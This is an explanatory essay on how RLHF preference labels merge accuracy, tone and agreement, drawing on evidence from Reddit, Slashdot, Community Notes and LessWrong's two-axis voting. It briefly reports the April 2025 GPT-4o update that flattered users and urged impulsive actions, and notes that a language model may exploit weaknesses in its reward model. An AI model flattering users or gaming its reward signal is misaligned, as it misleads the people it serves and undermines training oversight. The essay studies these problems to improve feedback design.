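# Separating the dimensions of human preference feedback: lessons from online voting and moderation

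## What is lost when several judgements become one preference?

Preference feedback records which outputs people like better. Developers use it to train language models, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shifts a model towards responses people are likely to prefer. RLHF became widely known when ChatGPT was released in late 2022, and is now one of several training stages. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, also describes a stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and a newer one in which an automatic check, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem, supplies the reward. Preferences are used where no such check exists, for instance to judge which of two explanations is clearer.

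A rater, meaning anyone who judges responses, paid or not, usually considers several things at once. One response may be more accurate, the other friendlier, shorter, or closer to what the rater already believed. Each of these qualities is a dimension, something a rater could judge separately. The standard question, "Which response is better?", names none of these dimensions, so the answer is an overall preference. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists what goes into the single number used in training: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the interface and the rater's psychology and culture.

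Websites ran into a similar problem years earlier. An upvote on a comment can mean that the comment is true, that it is funny, or that the voter is on the commenter's side. Some sites responded by adding a second vote, by asking for ratings on several named qualities, or by having users judge one another's votes. Their experience is evidence of what people do when asked to judge qualities separately, which AI developers would need to know before changing how they collect feedback.

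### How comparisons train a model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the version of RLHF that later work treats as standard. They used it to turn GPT-3, an OpenAI model that only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed requests.

The work had three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them. Second, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts from best to worst. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and each pair yields one label recording which response ranked higher. The team used these labels to train a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number instead of text, to give the higher-ranked response in each pair the higher score.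 Third, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty kept it close to the model from the first step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that without such a penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

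The middle step needs a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. The formula subtracts B's score from A's, then passes the difference through an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 0.4 and the formula gives 0.60, so A should win about six comparisons in ten. Scores of 101.4 and 101.0 would give the same probability, so a reward model's score has no meaning on its own.

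To fit a reward model, the developer uses the formula in reverse, starting with the recorded wins and looking for the scores that make them most probable. If A has beaten B in six comparisons out of ten, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 6/4, or about 0.405. A smaller gap would make A's six wins less probable, and a larger one would make B's four wins less probable. Real datasets seldom contain ten comparisons of the same pair, so the developer fits the model to labels pooled across thousands of prompts, and it learns whatever features of the text tend to go with winning.

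Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs. This saves a step, but it doesn't recover the raters' reasons, because the labels don't include them.

### Two responses with the same record

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a business plan is sound, and ten raters compare each of two responses with the same plain reference answer. The first response points out that the budget omits rent. It wins six of its ten comparisons because six raters care most about accuracy. The second praises the founder's vision and also wins six, because six raters enjoy the flattery. The stored data show only six wins and four losses for each response. The Bradley–Terry model therefore scores both 0.405 above the reference, and training on those scores would favour them equally.

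The same thing happens on a forum with a single-axis vote, where readers can only vote up or down, whatever their reasons. One comment scores +6 because six readers agree with it, and another scores +6 because six readers learned something from it, including a few who still think its conclusion is wrong. Anyone sorting the page by score sees two equally good comments. The +6 and the six wins are both examples of a collapsed signal, a single number or choice that merges judgements on several dimensions.

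Real pairs of responses usually differ in several ways at once. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on many models, in which a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second response, probably because it was accurate, but it was also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the label applies to the whole response. Over many such pairs, a reward model could learn to give higher scores to caveats as well as to correct answers.

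Developers often collect more feedback than they use for training. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about whether it made things up, gave harmful advice, or failed to follow the instruction. The team used those answers to help evaluate the finished models, but they trained the reward model only on the contractors' rankings of responses. Developers also tend to discard the strength of a preference. In its early work on Claude models, Anthropic used an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the team reduced each answer to a binary label before training.

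A preference label also does not record the instructions behind it. While collecting training data for InstructGPT, the team prioritized helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluations, it asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. Labels from the two phases look the same, even though "better" meant something different in each.

Even when the instructions stay the same, raters may judge responses by different criteria. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The disagreements could come from carelessness, close calls or raters consistently applying different standards, and these causes would call for different remedies. Ghafouri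 and colleagues also observe that combining the labels into one score per response removes even the evidence that raters disagreed.

In a prominent case from April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had introduced a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which are single-axis votes like those on websites. OpenAI judged that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem, but thought that each of several other changes in the update might also have contributed.

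Broader evidence shows a weaker effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human comparisons, using a language model to grade how much each response agreed with the user. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the response that agreed more, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

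| Dataset | Raters | Gap in favour of agreeable responses |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of the user | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public comparison site | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 points |

In all three datasets the most common outcome was a tie, and the gap was often widest where agreeing was appropriate because the user was right. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Raters in general therefore do not simply reward flattery, and the business-plan example illustrates what a label can hide without showing how often this happens. How much a label reflects flattery seems to depend on who is asked and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could only find this out by using a new grader to assess the text of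 the responses, because the stored preferences contained no information about flattery.

### What websites can add

Websites are worth studying partly because their data are available. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no openly released model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Contracts with data vendors often forbid publication. By contrast, X publishes data from Community Notes, a system in which users attach explanatory notes to posts and other users rate those notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) uses a public release covering almost five years, with 2.2 million notes, about 1.3 million raters and some 184 million ratings. X also publishes the scoring code, so researchers can remove some raters and see which notes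 would still have appeared.

Websites have also had time to revise their systems in response to failure. Lampe and Resnick's *Slash(dot) and Burn* studied the technology news site Slashdot after its staff had spent several years refining how users moderated comments. The study used the site's logs for two months of 2003, covering 489,948 comments and 293,608 moderation decisions. Lampe and Resnick argued that problems still present after so much tuning were likely to be subtle or fundamental. Slashdot's moderators gave a reason for each decision by picking a word such as "Insightful", "Funny" or "Troll". The word then moved the comment's score up or down by one, so "Funny" and "Insightful" each added the same single point.

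Website voters differ from paid raters in ways that limit the comparison, and the largest difference is that voters choose which items to judge. Slashdot moderators read the site as usual and moderated whichever comments they thought deserved it. Only 28% of comments were moderated, and the share fell from 59% for the earliest fifth of a discussion to 7% for the latest fifth. On Community Notes, about 20% of raters supply about 80% of the ratings, and they return to notes on the same authors' posts more than chance would predict. Paid raters work through assigned items. Ouyang and colleagues let contractors skip prompts whose meaning was very unclear, but contractors could not choose to focus on favourite topics or opponents.

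Website voters also tend to see how earlier voters voted. On Slashdot, a moderator raised or lowered a comment's current score, and could set the display to hide low-scoring comments. A contractor comparing two newly generated responses sees no earlier score that could influence the choice.

OpenAI's contractors and Slashdot's moderators also differed in training. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors based on a screening test, gave them detailed written instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Slashdot's moderators had guidelines too, but they qualified through karma, a running score based on their activity on the site and how their comments were received.

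These differences matter more for some findings than for others. A developer may learn little about assigned comparisons from results that depend on which comments attract votes or on voters copying one another. The website evidence should transfer better on whether people can judge two qualities separately when a form asks them to, because that question is more general. Lambert lists transfer between paid and volunteer raters among the field's open questions.

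Forum votes are also used to train language models. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, describe datasets that turn these votes directly into training pairs, on the assumption that people prefer the answer with more upvotes. A model trained on such pairs is shaped by whatever mixture of reasons the voters had. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect votes from self-selected users within the product.

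The obvious remedy is decomposed feedback, in which raters judge each dimension separately. But an overall preference is quick to give and lets a rater weigh accuracy against tone for the case at hand, without anyone having to specify the weights. Separate judgements take more of each rater's time, and Lambert notes that richer forms of feedback require a more complicated collection setup. The judgements may also be less separate than they look, because a rater's general impression can colour every individual rating, which is known as the halo effect. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a more basic worry, that some raters answer without having a real preference; when they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Asking such raters five questions instead of one might only produce more empty answers. The reinforcement learning step also still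 needs one score per response, so somebody has to combine the separate judgements. It remains a question whether separating the dimensions gives a better training signal, and how much extra work that would take.

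## What does a single vote on a website record?

A single-axis vote is supposed to measure how good an item is, but the total also depends on whether voters agree with the view expressed, how earlier voters voted, and which readers vote. A separate vote for agreement might remove the first influence, but it wouldn't stop voters from copying earlier ones or bring in the majority of readers, who don't vote.

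### Disagreement

Much of the evidence comes from Reddit, a discussion site divided into thousands of communities called subreddits. Users vote posts and comments up or down. An item's score is roughly its upvotes minus its downvotes, and it affects how prominently the item appears. By custom, a downvote means that something doesn't belong in the subreddit, whether or not the voter agrees with it.

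Users often ignore this custom. Graham and Rodriguez (2021), in *The Sociomateriality of Rating and Ranking Devices on Social Media*, analysed more than half a million Reddit comments that mentioned voting. They found that users rarely vote, or talk about voting, as Reddit intends, and that users make and enforce their own rules. People who write about voting may not be typical voters, so we can't use the study to estimate what share of downvotes express disagreement. Researchers who use Reddit scores as data have grown cautious about them. *The Language of Approval* (2025), for example, treats a score as a sign of community approval, not a guarantee of accuracy or quality.

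The subreddit r/unpopularopinion tried to change what a vote means by asking members to upvote opinions that really are unpopular, which often means upvoting something they dislike. According to *Subreddit R/unpopularopinion* (2019), members complained that this wasn't happening, because experienced Reddit users kept upvoting whatever they wanted to see more of. But many voters may never have seen the instruction. It appeared in a tooltip that the redesigned site and the mobile app did not show, and popular posts reached Reddit's front page, where outsiders also voted on them.

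Outsiders may come to political communities just to vote against the other side. People interviewed about gun subreddits for *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024) commonly named "brigading", or coordinated mass downvoting, as a major problem. Downvotes also lower the writer's site-wide karma, so expressing an unwelcome opinion in one subreddit can damage a user's reputation in others.

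### Removing the downvote

Some communities responded by hiding the downvote button. Yarosh (2017), working with Stuart Geiger and Tom Wilson, read the discussions in eight subreddits that had done so. One reason members gave for hiding it was that people downvoted over differences of taste or personal disagreements. Objectors replied that the community needed downvotes to flag spam, irrelevant posts and false claims. Both could be right, since people used the same button for both purposes, and hiding it removed the useful signal along with the unwanted one. Four of the eight subreddits brought the button back, one after only ten hours. Even while it was hidden, people could still downvote with keyboard shortcuts or on mobile.

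In *Upvotes?*, Papakyriakopoulos, Engelmann and Winecoff (2023) used a language model to classify the arguments in 155 million comments from 55 political subreddits. Nine of these subreddits had changed their voting buttons, and the researchers compared each with a similar subreddit that had not. After seven subreddits hid the downvote, their comments contained more reasoned argument and less demagogic rhetoric, meaning emotional, unsupported or us-against-them claims. The raw changes were modest. On r/politics, unsupported arguments fell from 11% to 9% of comments, while factual or structured arguments rose from 47% to 49%. When six of the seven later also hid the upvote, demagogic rhetoric increased again. Moderators chose when to make these changes, and the researchers describe their results as mainly observational.

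Other studies found different effects on participation. Khern-am-nuai, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *Haters Gonna Hate?*, found that a discussion forum got more posts and replies after it removed downvotes, but the average sentiment of the replies didn't change significantly. Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, found that a restaurant-review site received fewer but better reviews.

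These studies measured what people wrote. They didn't test whether the remaining upvotes were a better guide to quality, and there is reason to doubt that they were, since readers can still upvote a comment because they agree with it. A low score also becomes harder to interpret, because a comment that many people disliked now looks the same as one that few people read.

### Earlier votes

Comments with high early scores might get more upvotes because the scores attract votes or because the comments are good. To separate the two explanations, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on a news-aggregation site they could not name. They randomly gave each of 101,281 comments a first upvote, a first downvote or no extra vote, so the three groups should have been equally good on average.

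MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* reports that the next person to view a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than if it had been left alone. This advantage accumulated, and the comments' final ratings were 25% higher on average. An extra downvote also attracted further downvotes, but other users added enough upvotes to cancel the effect. The herding appeared in stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics, IT, fun or general news.

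One possible explanation was that the fake upvote drew in people who upvote everything. The team could check this because it had repeated observations of the same users. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team found little evidence for it. The extra votes did bring in more voters, but they also altered the proportion of upvotes within groups of similar users, which suggests that some people changed their opinions.

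In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on 93,019 Reddit posts and 96,486 comments. They removed their own vote from each total before comparing the groups. Their results differed from the earlier ones, especially for downvotes.

| Items | Effect of one extra upvote on the final score | Effect of one extra downvote |
|---|---|---|
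| Comments on the unnamed news site | +25% | No lasting change |
| Posts on Reddit | +11% | −5% |
| Comments on Reddit | No clear gain | −37% |

Part of the difference may come from how the sites order comments. Reddit ranks them by score, so an early downvote can push a comment down the page, where fewer people see it. The other site ordered comments by time. The Reddit figures therefore combine the effects of social influence and lost visibility. They are also rough, because a few items with very large scores strongly affect the averages.

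*Culling the herd* (2016), which reports randomised experiments with "likes" on a video-on-demand service, tentatively suggests that herding affects ratings less when people have outside information about quality. People can often find reviews of a film elsewhere, but usually not of a new comment. Sites can't easily find out about herding by asking their users. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on their votes.

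Since 2013, Reddit has let moderators hide comment scores for up to a day. *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit* (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020) compared 68 matched software and data-science subreddits that either showed or hid scores. The subreddits that hid scores had more comments of both high and low quality, but fewer containing code, which takes more effort to write. The study did not test whether hiding scores made votes more independent. Even when scores are hidden, votes can affect the order in which readers see comments.

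### Who votes

*Consumers and Curators* (2017) tracked people's activity on Reddit and found that about half of the participants voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions with the site. Those who did vote seldom looked at a post's comments first, and some rarely opened its content before voting.

Product ratings show the effect of selective voting more clearly, because researchers can ask everyone to rate the same product. *When the Stars Shine Too Bright* (Schneider, Weinmann and colleagues, 2020) describes such a study by Hu and colleagues. On Amazon, ratings of a music CD formed a J shape, with many one-star ratings, even more five-star ratings and few in between. When Hu and colleagues had every participant in a controlled experiment rate the same CD, most ratings fell in the middle. Only 3% of participants gave it five stars and 7% gave it one.

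Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to two kinds of selection. People who expect to dislike a product don't buy it, which raises the average rating. Buyers with moderate opinions are less likely to post a rating, which leaves fewer ratings in the middle of the scale. The comparison shows that an average of voluntary ratings can differ substantially from the average opinion, even if every rating is sincere. Because the experiment removed both kinds of selection at once, it doesn't show how much each contributes.

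### How closely scores match other judgements

Researchers have also compared final scores with judgements collected separately. In one experiment, people saw pairs of images from a subreddit and chose the one they preferred. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) reanalysed the choices and found that the Reddit scores predicted them as well as polling 2.39 people would. Knowing which image had the higher score was therefore less informative than asking three people, even though most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

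Scores still carry some information about how much an article appeals to voters. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) estimated the score each article on Reddit and Hacker News would have received if equal numbers of users had seen it. Articles with higher estimates generally received higher actual scores, although articles with similar estimates could receive very different ones. The study uses "quality" to mean appeal to voters, so its estimates correct for unequal exposure but don't separate accuracy from agreement.

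Votes on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, can be compared with more deliberate judgements. In late 2019, its members reviewed nominated posts from 2018 and voted on them again. Users then compared these votes with each post's karma, which here means the post's score. The correlation was 0.355 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Excluding one post that reviewers had heavily downvoted because of its author raised it to 0.425. A straight line based on karma would therefore account for about 13% of the variation in review votes, or 18% without that post, which are the squares of the correlations.

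Karma and later judgement are therefore positively correlated, but karma is a poor substitute for later judgement. The comparison can't show why they differ. Some users suspected herding, because the relationship seemed to weaken above about 150 karma. But LessWrong had also changed the strength of its votes in June 2018, so karma from before and after the change isn't strictly comparable. Members could best judge posts they had read, and high-karma posts had more readers, which may have raised the correlation. Including only nominated posts probably lowered it, since most weak posts never entered the comparison. The review wasn't a pure measure of quality either, as the votes against the unpopular author show.

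A small experiment on the same forum tested herding more directly. In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern used a coin flip to decide whether the first comment on a post would announce an upvote or a downvote. The eight posts with a positive first comment averaged 44 karma and the nine with a negative one averaged 21, but one post with 120 karma accounted for much of the gap. With only 17 posts, the result is inconclusive.

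### Which distortions a second vote could cure

A site could add a second vote so that readers can judge quality and agreement separately. The table shows which distortions this might correct, and which would remain in two kinds of feedback on AI models.

| Distortion | Could a second vote cure it? | Paid raters with assigned items and no visible votes | Thumbs-up data from chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
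| Agreement mixed with quality | Possibly | Remains | Remains |
| Herding on earlier votes | No | Absent | Absent in private chats |
| Self-selection | No | Mostly removed | Remains |

Of the three, a second vote directly addresses only agreement. Paying raters doesn't remove the effect of agreement if the form still asks only which response is better, and thumbs-up clicks can reward agreement too, as the GPT-4o episode suggested. A second vote would depend on people using it as intended, and r/unpopularopinion shows the risk of relying on instructions that voters may not see. A label on the button itself may work better. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues mention research by Stroud and colleagues in which whether a button was labeled "recommend", "like" or "respect" affected how often and how widely people used it.

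Herding would affect two visible vote totals as easily as one. The remedy is to hide earlier votes and stop them from determining what people see, as paid comparisons and private chats already do. The 25% effect that Muchnik and colleagues found is therefore a reason to distrust forum scores as training data, but little reason to distrust labels from contractors working independently.

Adding a second vote would not remove self-selection, because the same people would still decide whether to vote. A second button would have done little for Slashdot's neglected late comments, since few people would have pressed it. Assigning items to hired raters fixes most of this because raters with moderate opinions have to answer too, although the developer still chooses whom to hire. Thumbs-up data comes from volunteers, but a developer could instead ask a random sample of users for ratings. *Online Review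 Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* supports this approach, finding that requested product reviews are more representative. Some users would still ignore the request, and those who answered would still need a way to say that a response was accurate but unwelcome.

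## Does a second vote separate agreement from quality?

In 2022, LessWrong began giving readers two votes on each new comment, one for its overall value and one for whether they agree with it. Some readers clearly use the two votes to express different judgements. But on the EA Forum, which adopted the same system, comments that score high on one vote usually score high on the other. This may be because widely read comments tend to collect more of both votes, rather than because readers confuse agreement with quality.

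### The trial threads

LessWrong's team tried several designs on individual threads before choosing one. jimrandomh (2022) introduced the most elaborate in *Open Thread* on 3 January 2022. Readers kept the usual overall vote and could also rate each comment on four scales: true or false, hits the mark or misses the point ("Aim"), clear or muddled, and seeks truth or seeks conflict. They could add reactions for scepticism, enthusiasm, surprise and empathy. Only the overall vote affected the commenter's karma. The ballot was also meant to show people, including those who seldom voted, what the team thought made a comment good or bad.

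The table gives the scores of six comments on that thread. A dash means no score appeared, either because nobody had voted on that scale or because the votes cancelled out.

| Comment | Overall | Truth | Aim | Clarity | Seeking truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint that the system slows down voting and reading | 47 | 4 | 12 | 19 | 8 |
| Request for a guide to careers in AI safety | 22 | – | 2 | 2 | 12 |
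| Suggestion to offer the ballot to newcomers | 20 | 2 | −6 | – | −9 |
| Complaint that the scales overlap | 19 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Objection to yellow-face icons | 19 | 4 | 12 | 2 | – |
| Explanation of the ballot's purpose | 13 | – | 5 | 3 | 17 |

The user who complained about overlap thought the scales were too strongly correlated to be worth separating, and expected a final version to have two or three. These scores do differ from scale to scale, and the suggestion about newcomers did well overall despite negative scores on two scales. But the numbers are small, and votes from users with more karma counted for more, so a few experienced users could have produced the −9. Many participants found the ballot overwhelming, and some couldn't tell what "Aim" meant.

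Another trial offered just two votes, overall and agreement. The team ran it on a post about distressing events in the community, with the writer's permission, because they thought such discussions tended to go badly under the usual system. One participant tested the design by commenting "Yudkowsky is so awesome!!", praise for LessWrong's founder that many readers might agree with but few would consider a contribution. Readers agreed with the comment but downvoted it, as the participant had hoped.

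Participants also differed in how readily they used each vote. One cast many more agreement votes than overall votes because they had opinions about many comments they considered just OK. Another was slower to agree than to upvote because the discussion was about conversations they hadn't heard.

### The system LessWrong chose

On 24 June 2022, LessWrong introduced the two votes on all new comment threads. For each vote, a reader can abstain or cast a normal or strong vote, either positive or negative. This makes five options per vote and 25 combinations. The weight of a strong vote grows roughly with the logarithm of the voter's karma, so established users' strong votes count for more, but each further increase in weight takes a much larger increase in karma.

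Only the overall vote changes the writer's karma and the order in which comments appear. The site also displays the agreement total. A new comment starts with an automatic overall upvote from its writer and no agreement vote.

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. *"Two-factor" voting ("two dimensional": karma, agreement) for EA forum?* (david_reinstein, 2022) proposed the system for the forum on 25 June, one day after LessWrong launched it. The forum's team first planned to let writers opt in, but this produced results too slowly. By September 2022 they had enabled the two votes on all new comment threads, with the same rule that only the overall vote affects karma and sorting.

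### What users hoped to gain

Supporters mainly wanted to reward useful comments that they thought were wrong. In *Add Agree/Disagree Voting*, a user of The Motte (a debate forum that was moving off Reddit) quotes the reasons in LessWrong's announcement. The announcement's writer felt freer to upvote comments they weren't sure were true, because the upvote would no longer look like an endorsement. They could also agree with a common opinion without giving karma to someone for repeating it at length.

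Separating the two votes was also meant to make downvotes clearer. A reader can downvote a rude comment that defends an unpopular position without casting an agreement vote, so other people who hold that position have less reason to expect downvotes for defending it.

The announcement's writer had already seen comments with positive karma and heavy disagreement that they believed readers would once have downvoted heavily. They didn't identify the comments, to avoid singling people out. This is a plausible early sign of success, but it depends on a guess about how readers would have voted under the old system. A better test would randomly assign threads to have one type of vote or two, then compare the karma of dissenting comments.

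### Objections to the second vote

Some users disliked making two decisions. One felt forced to think about the exact difference between the two judgements on every comment, and expected that they would ignore the second button. Another feared that readers would click "disagree" where they would once have written a reply explaining why. Nobody has to cast both votes, so the two totals may come from different people, which makes them harder to interpret.

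It can also be unclear what a reader is agreeing with, because a long comment may contain one claim that they accept and two that they reject. One LessWrong user tried posting the claims in their comment as separate replies, so that people could vote on each. david_reinstein suggested letting writers specify the claim to be voted on. LessWrong later added a larger set of reactions, and in June 2023 it tried inline reactions, which readers attach to a particular passage. These reactions are more specific, but they can be harder to analyse if their labels change. In *Reacts now enabled on 100% of posts, though still just experimenting*, the team warned that it might reword a reaction after people had used it, so some earlier clicks could have meant something slightly different.

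A deeper objection was that agreement isn't the same as truth. One prominent critic had wanted readers to judge whether a comment's claims were true, and thought that "agree" would instead record how much people wanted to promote the comment. Others already read "agree" as "I think this is true" and saw little difference. During the January trial, some users had preferred "agree" because a verdict depends on the reader as well as the comment. Changing the label to "true" might remind voters to judge whether the claims are true, but it wouldn't make them better informed.

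Early results on the EA Forum give some reason for caution. One user listed the comments with the highest agreement scores of 2022, and another noticed that all of them defended someone or something against criticism or questioning, mostly the movement's leaders or their decisions. Voters may have agreed because the defences were correct, but they could also have voted out of loyalty.

Other users wanted agreement to affect ranking. One used to vote by how glad they were to see a comment multiplied by how much they agreed with it, and thought this was a good guide to what others should read. A team member replied that this depends on the thread, since readers with a question need the correct answer near the top, while an exploratory discussion may benefit more from a surprising argument that most people reject. The team member expected people to upvote correct answers anyway. Another user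 proposed a slider that would let the writer of a post set how much agreement counts.

### One click or two

The critic who wanted a vote on truth also thought most people would use only one of two separate votes. They proposed instead that readers record both judgements with a single click on one of four buttons arranged like a compass, with good and bad on one axis and true and false on the other. Holding the button down would make the vote strong.

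This design would have been quicker to use and would have recorded a pair of judgements from every voter. But it would have forced people to give judgements they didn't have. One user wanted to be able to thank an expert for an explanation without voting on whether it was correct. Another didn't want to have to reward or punish a writer every time they judged a claim true or false. The compass also allowed only nine states, counting abstention, compared with 25 for the separate votes. Some users found it easier to make the two decisions one at a time.

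The critic predicted that people would stop using the second vote, while another user predicted that they would use it "a ton, reliably, forever". A few examples from the EA Forum in November 2022 suggest that people did use it, though not always as intended. One comment, about persuading Jeff Bezos to fund other causes, had 11 overall votes and seven agreement votes. The user who pointed this out then posted a poll and asked people to answer only with the agreement buttons. The poll still received 17 overall votes, which added up to 3 points. The user suspected that people had confused the buttons, though some may have disliked the poll.

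### Why the two scores rise together

The EA Forum user who listed the highest-scoring comments also plotted karma against agreement and reported a strong relationship, but gave no correlation coefficient. Other users then discussed three explanations.

The first is that people favour what they already believe. They may sincerely try to judge a comment's usefulness but rate it too highly because they agree with it, which resembles the halo effect.

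The second explanation is that informed readers tend to agree with true comments, which also tend to be more useful than false ones. The two scores would then be related even if everyone judged each quality perfectly. They would be independent only if readers ignored truth when judging usefulness.

The third explanation is shared readership. Suppose that half of a comment's readers upvote it, a quarter agree with it, and the two votes are independent. An eighth of readers should then do both, since 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The table shows three comments that differ only in how many people read them.

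| Readers | Upvotes | Agreement votes | Expected to cast both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |

The upvote and agreement totals correlate at exactly 1, even though each reader's two votes are unrelated. Judged by the share of readers who cast each vote, the three comments are also equally good and equally agreeable. The correlation here therefore requires neither bias nor any difference in truth, although the user who had proposed those first two explanations thought the third might reduce to them.

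Differences in readership can even make upvotes and agreement appear to rise together when the shares of readers casting them move in opposite directions. Suppose one comment has 20 readers, of whom 60% upvote it and 20% agree with it, for totals of 12 and 4. Another has 200 readers, of whom 40% upvote it and 30% agree with it, for totals of 80 and 60. The second comment has higher totals on both votes, even though a smaller share of its readers upvoted it.

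This effect depends on the average vote. If the average votes per reader are unrelated to each other and to the number of readers, then:

Covariance of the two totals = variance in readership × mean overall vote per reader × mean agreement vote per reader

Covariance is positive when two totals tend to be high together. If readers disagree as often as they agree, the last term is zero and differences in readership create no relationship between the totals. If the average karma vote and the average agreement vote are both positive, differences in readership create a positive relationship. Most people who vote on the EA Forum upvote, so the average karma vote is plausibly positive. The average agreement vote would still need checking.

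Readership also varies for reasons other than quality. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, the rank correlation between articles' estimated appeal and their scores was 0.8 on Hacker News but only 0.54 on Reddit's r/worldnews. The readership of comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum may vary in a similar way. Sorting by overall votes alone also links the two totals, because early upvotes move a comment up the page, where more people see it and can agree with it.

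One user suspected that readership contributed most to the relationship on the EA Forum. That is plausible, but the plot can't confirm it because all three explanations predict the same upward slope.

### Data that could separate the explanations

The most useful data would show how each reader cast both votes and who read the comment without voting. Researchers could then compare people who read the same comment, so that differences in readership would not affect the comparison.

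If upvotes and agreement votes were unrelated on the comment with 200 readers, 100 upvotes and 50 agreement votes, about 25 of the 50 people who agreed would also have upvoted it. If 45 of them had, the upvote rate would be 90% among those who agreed and 37% among everyone else, which would be strong evidence of a link between each reader's two votes. The public totals would be 100 and 50 in both cases, so they can't be used to tell whether the votes are linked.

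Such a link still wouldn't prove bias, because someone who believes a claim has a good reason to find it useful. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could randomly show people one of two comments that argue equally well for opposite conclusions. If people gave more overall upvotes to whichever conclusion they already held, they would be favouring their own side. Researchers could also take factual claims that experts had checked separately and test whether readers upvoted false claims they agreed with more than true ones they rejected.

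Ratios would be easier to obtain than individual votes. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for LessWrong, already displays the ratio of agreeing to disagreeing votes by default. Neither the share of agreement voters who agree nor the share of overall voters who upvote automatically rises with readership. If the two shares were still strongly related across comments, readership would be a poor explanation for the pattern.

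Ratios are unreliable when few people vote. Three agree votes out of four and 30 out of 40 are both 75%, but the second is much better evidence of broad support. One EA Forum user suggested adding five imaginary votes to each side, which would change the first ratio to 8 out of 14 (57%) and the second to 35 out of 50 (70%). Ratios also leave out people who read a comment but didn't vote, who may differ from those who did.

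The public data are too limited for most of these tests. *lesswrong 260509*, a crawl of 906,338 LessWrong comments up to May 2026, includes each comment's overall score and number of votes. It has no agreement scores and no individual votes, so researchers can't use it even to repeat the EA Forum plot. Votes are also weighted, so a score of +9 might come from nine new users or from a few established ones.

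### Useful comments that people reject

Comments with high karma and low agreement are the clearest sign that the second vote adds information. One EA Forum user wrote that they couldn't imagine strongly disagreeing with a comment and still wanting more people to see it. Readers upvoted this comment but also voted to disagree with it. One replied that it deserved an upvote for contributing to the discussion, but that they disagreed and wanted to say so. So at least some people use the two votes as intended.

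The totals alone can't show how common this is. Suppose every vote is worth one point and a comment has +10 karma and −9 agreement. Perhaps ten people upvoted it and nine of them also disagreed, so those nine separated the two judgements. Or perhaps 19 supporters upvoted it without voting on agreement, while nine opponents both downvoted it and disagreed. In that case nobody gave different answers to the two questions, and the gap appeared only because the supporters didn't cast agreement votes. The number of karma votes would help distinguish these cases, since the first has ten and the second has 28.

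One user asked for a search for comments with high karma and strong disagreement, reasoning that the karma on such comments probably reflected good arguments rather than agreement. This could help readers find unfamiliar arguments, but it would also return comments that had divided their readers into two camps. Requiring every rater to answer both questions would distinguish the two cases, though some answers would come from people who had no opinion.

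## Do ratings on several dimensions carry separate information?

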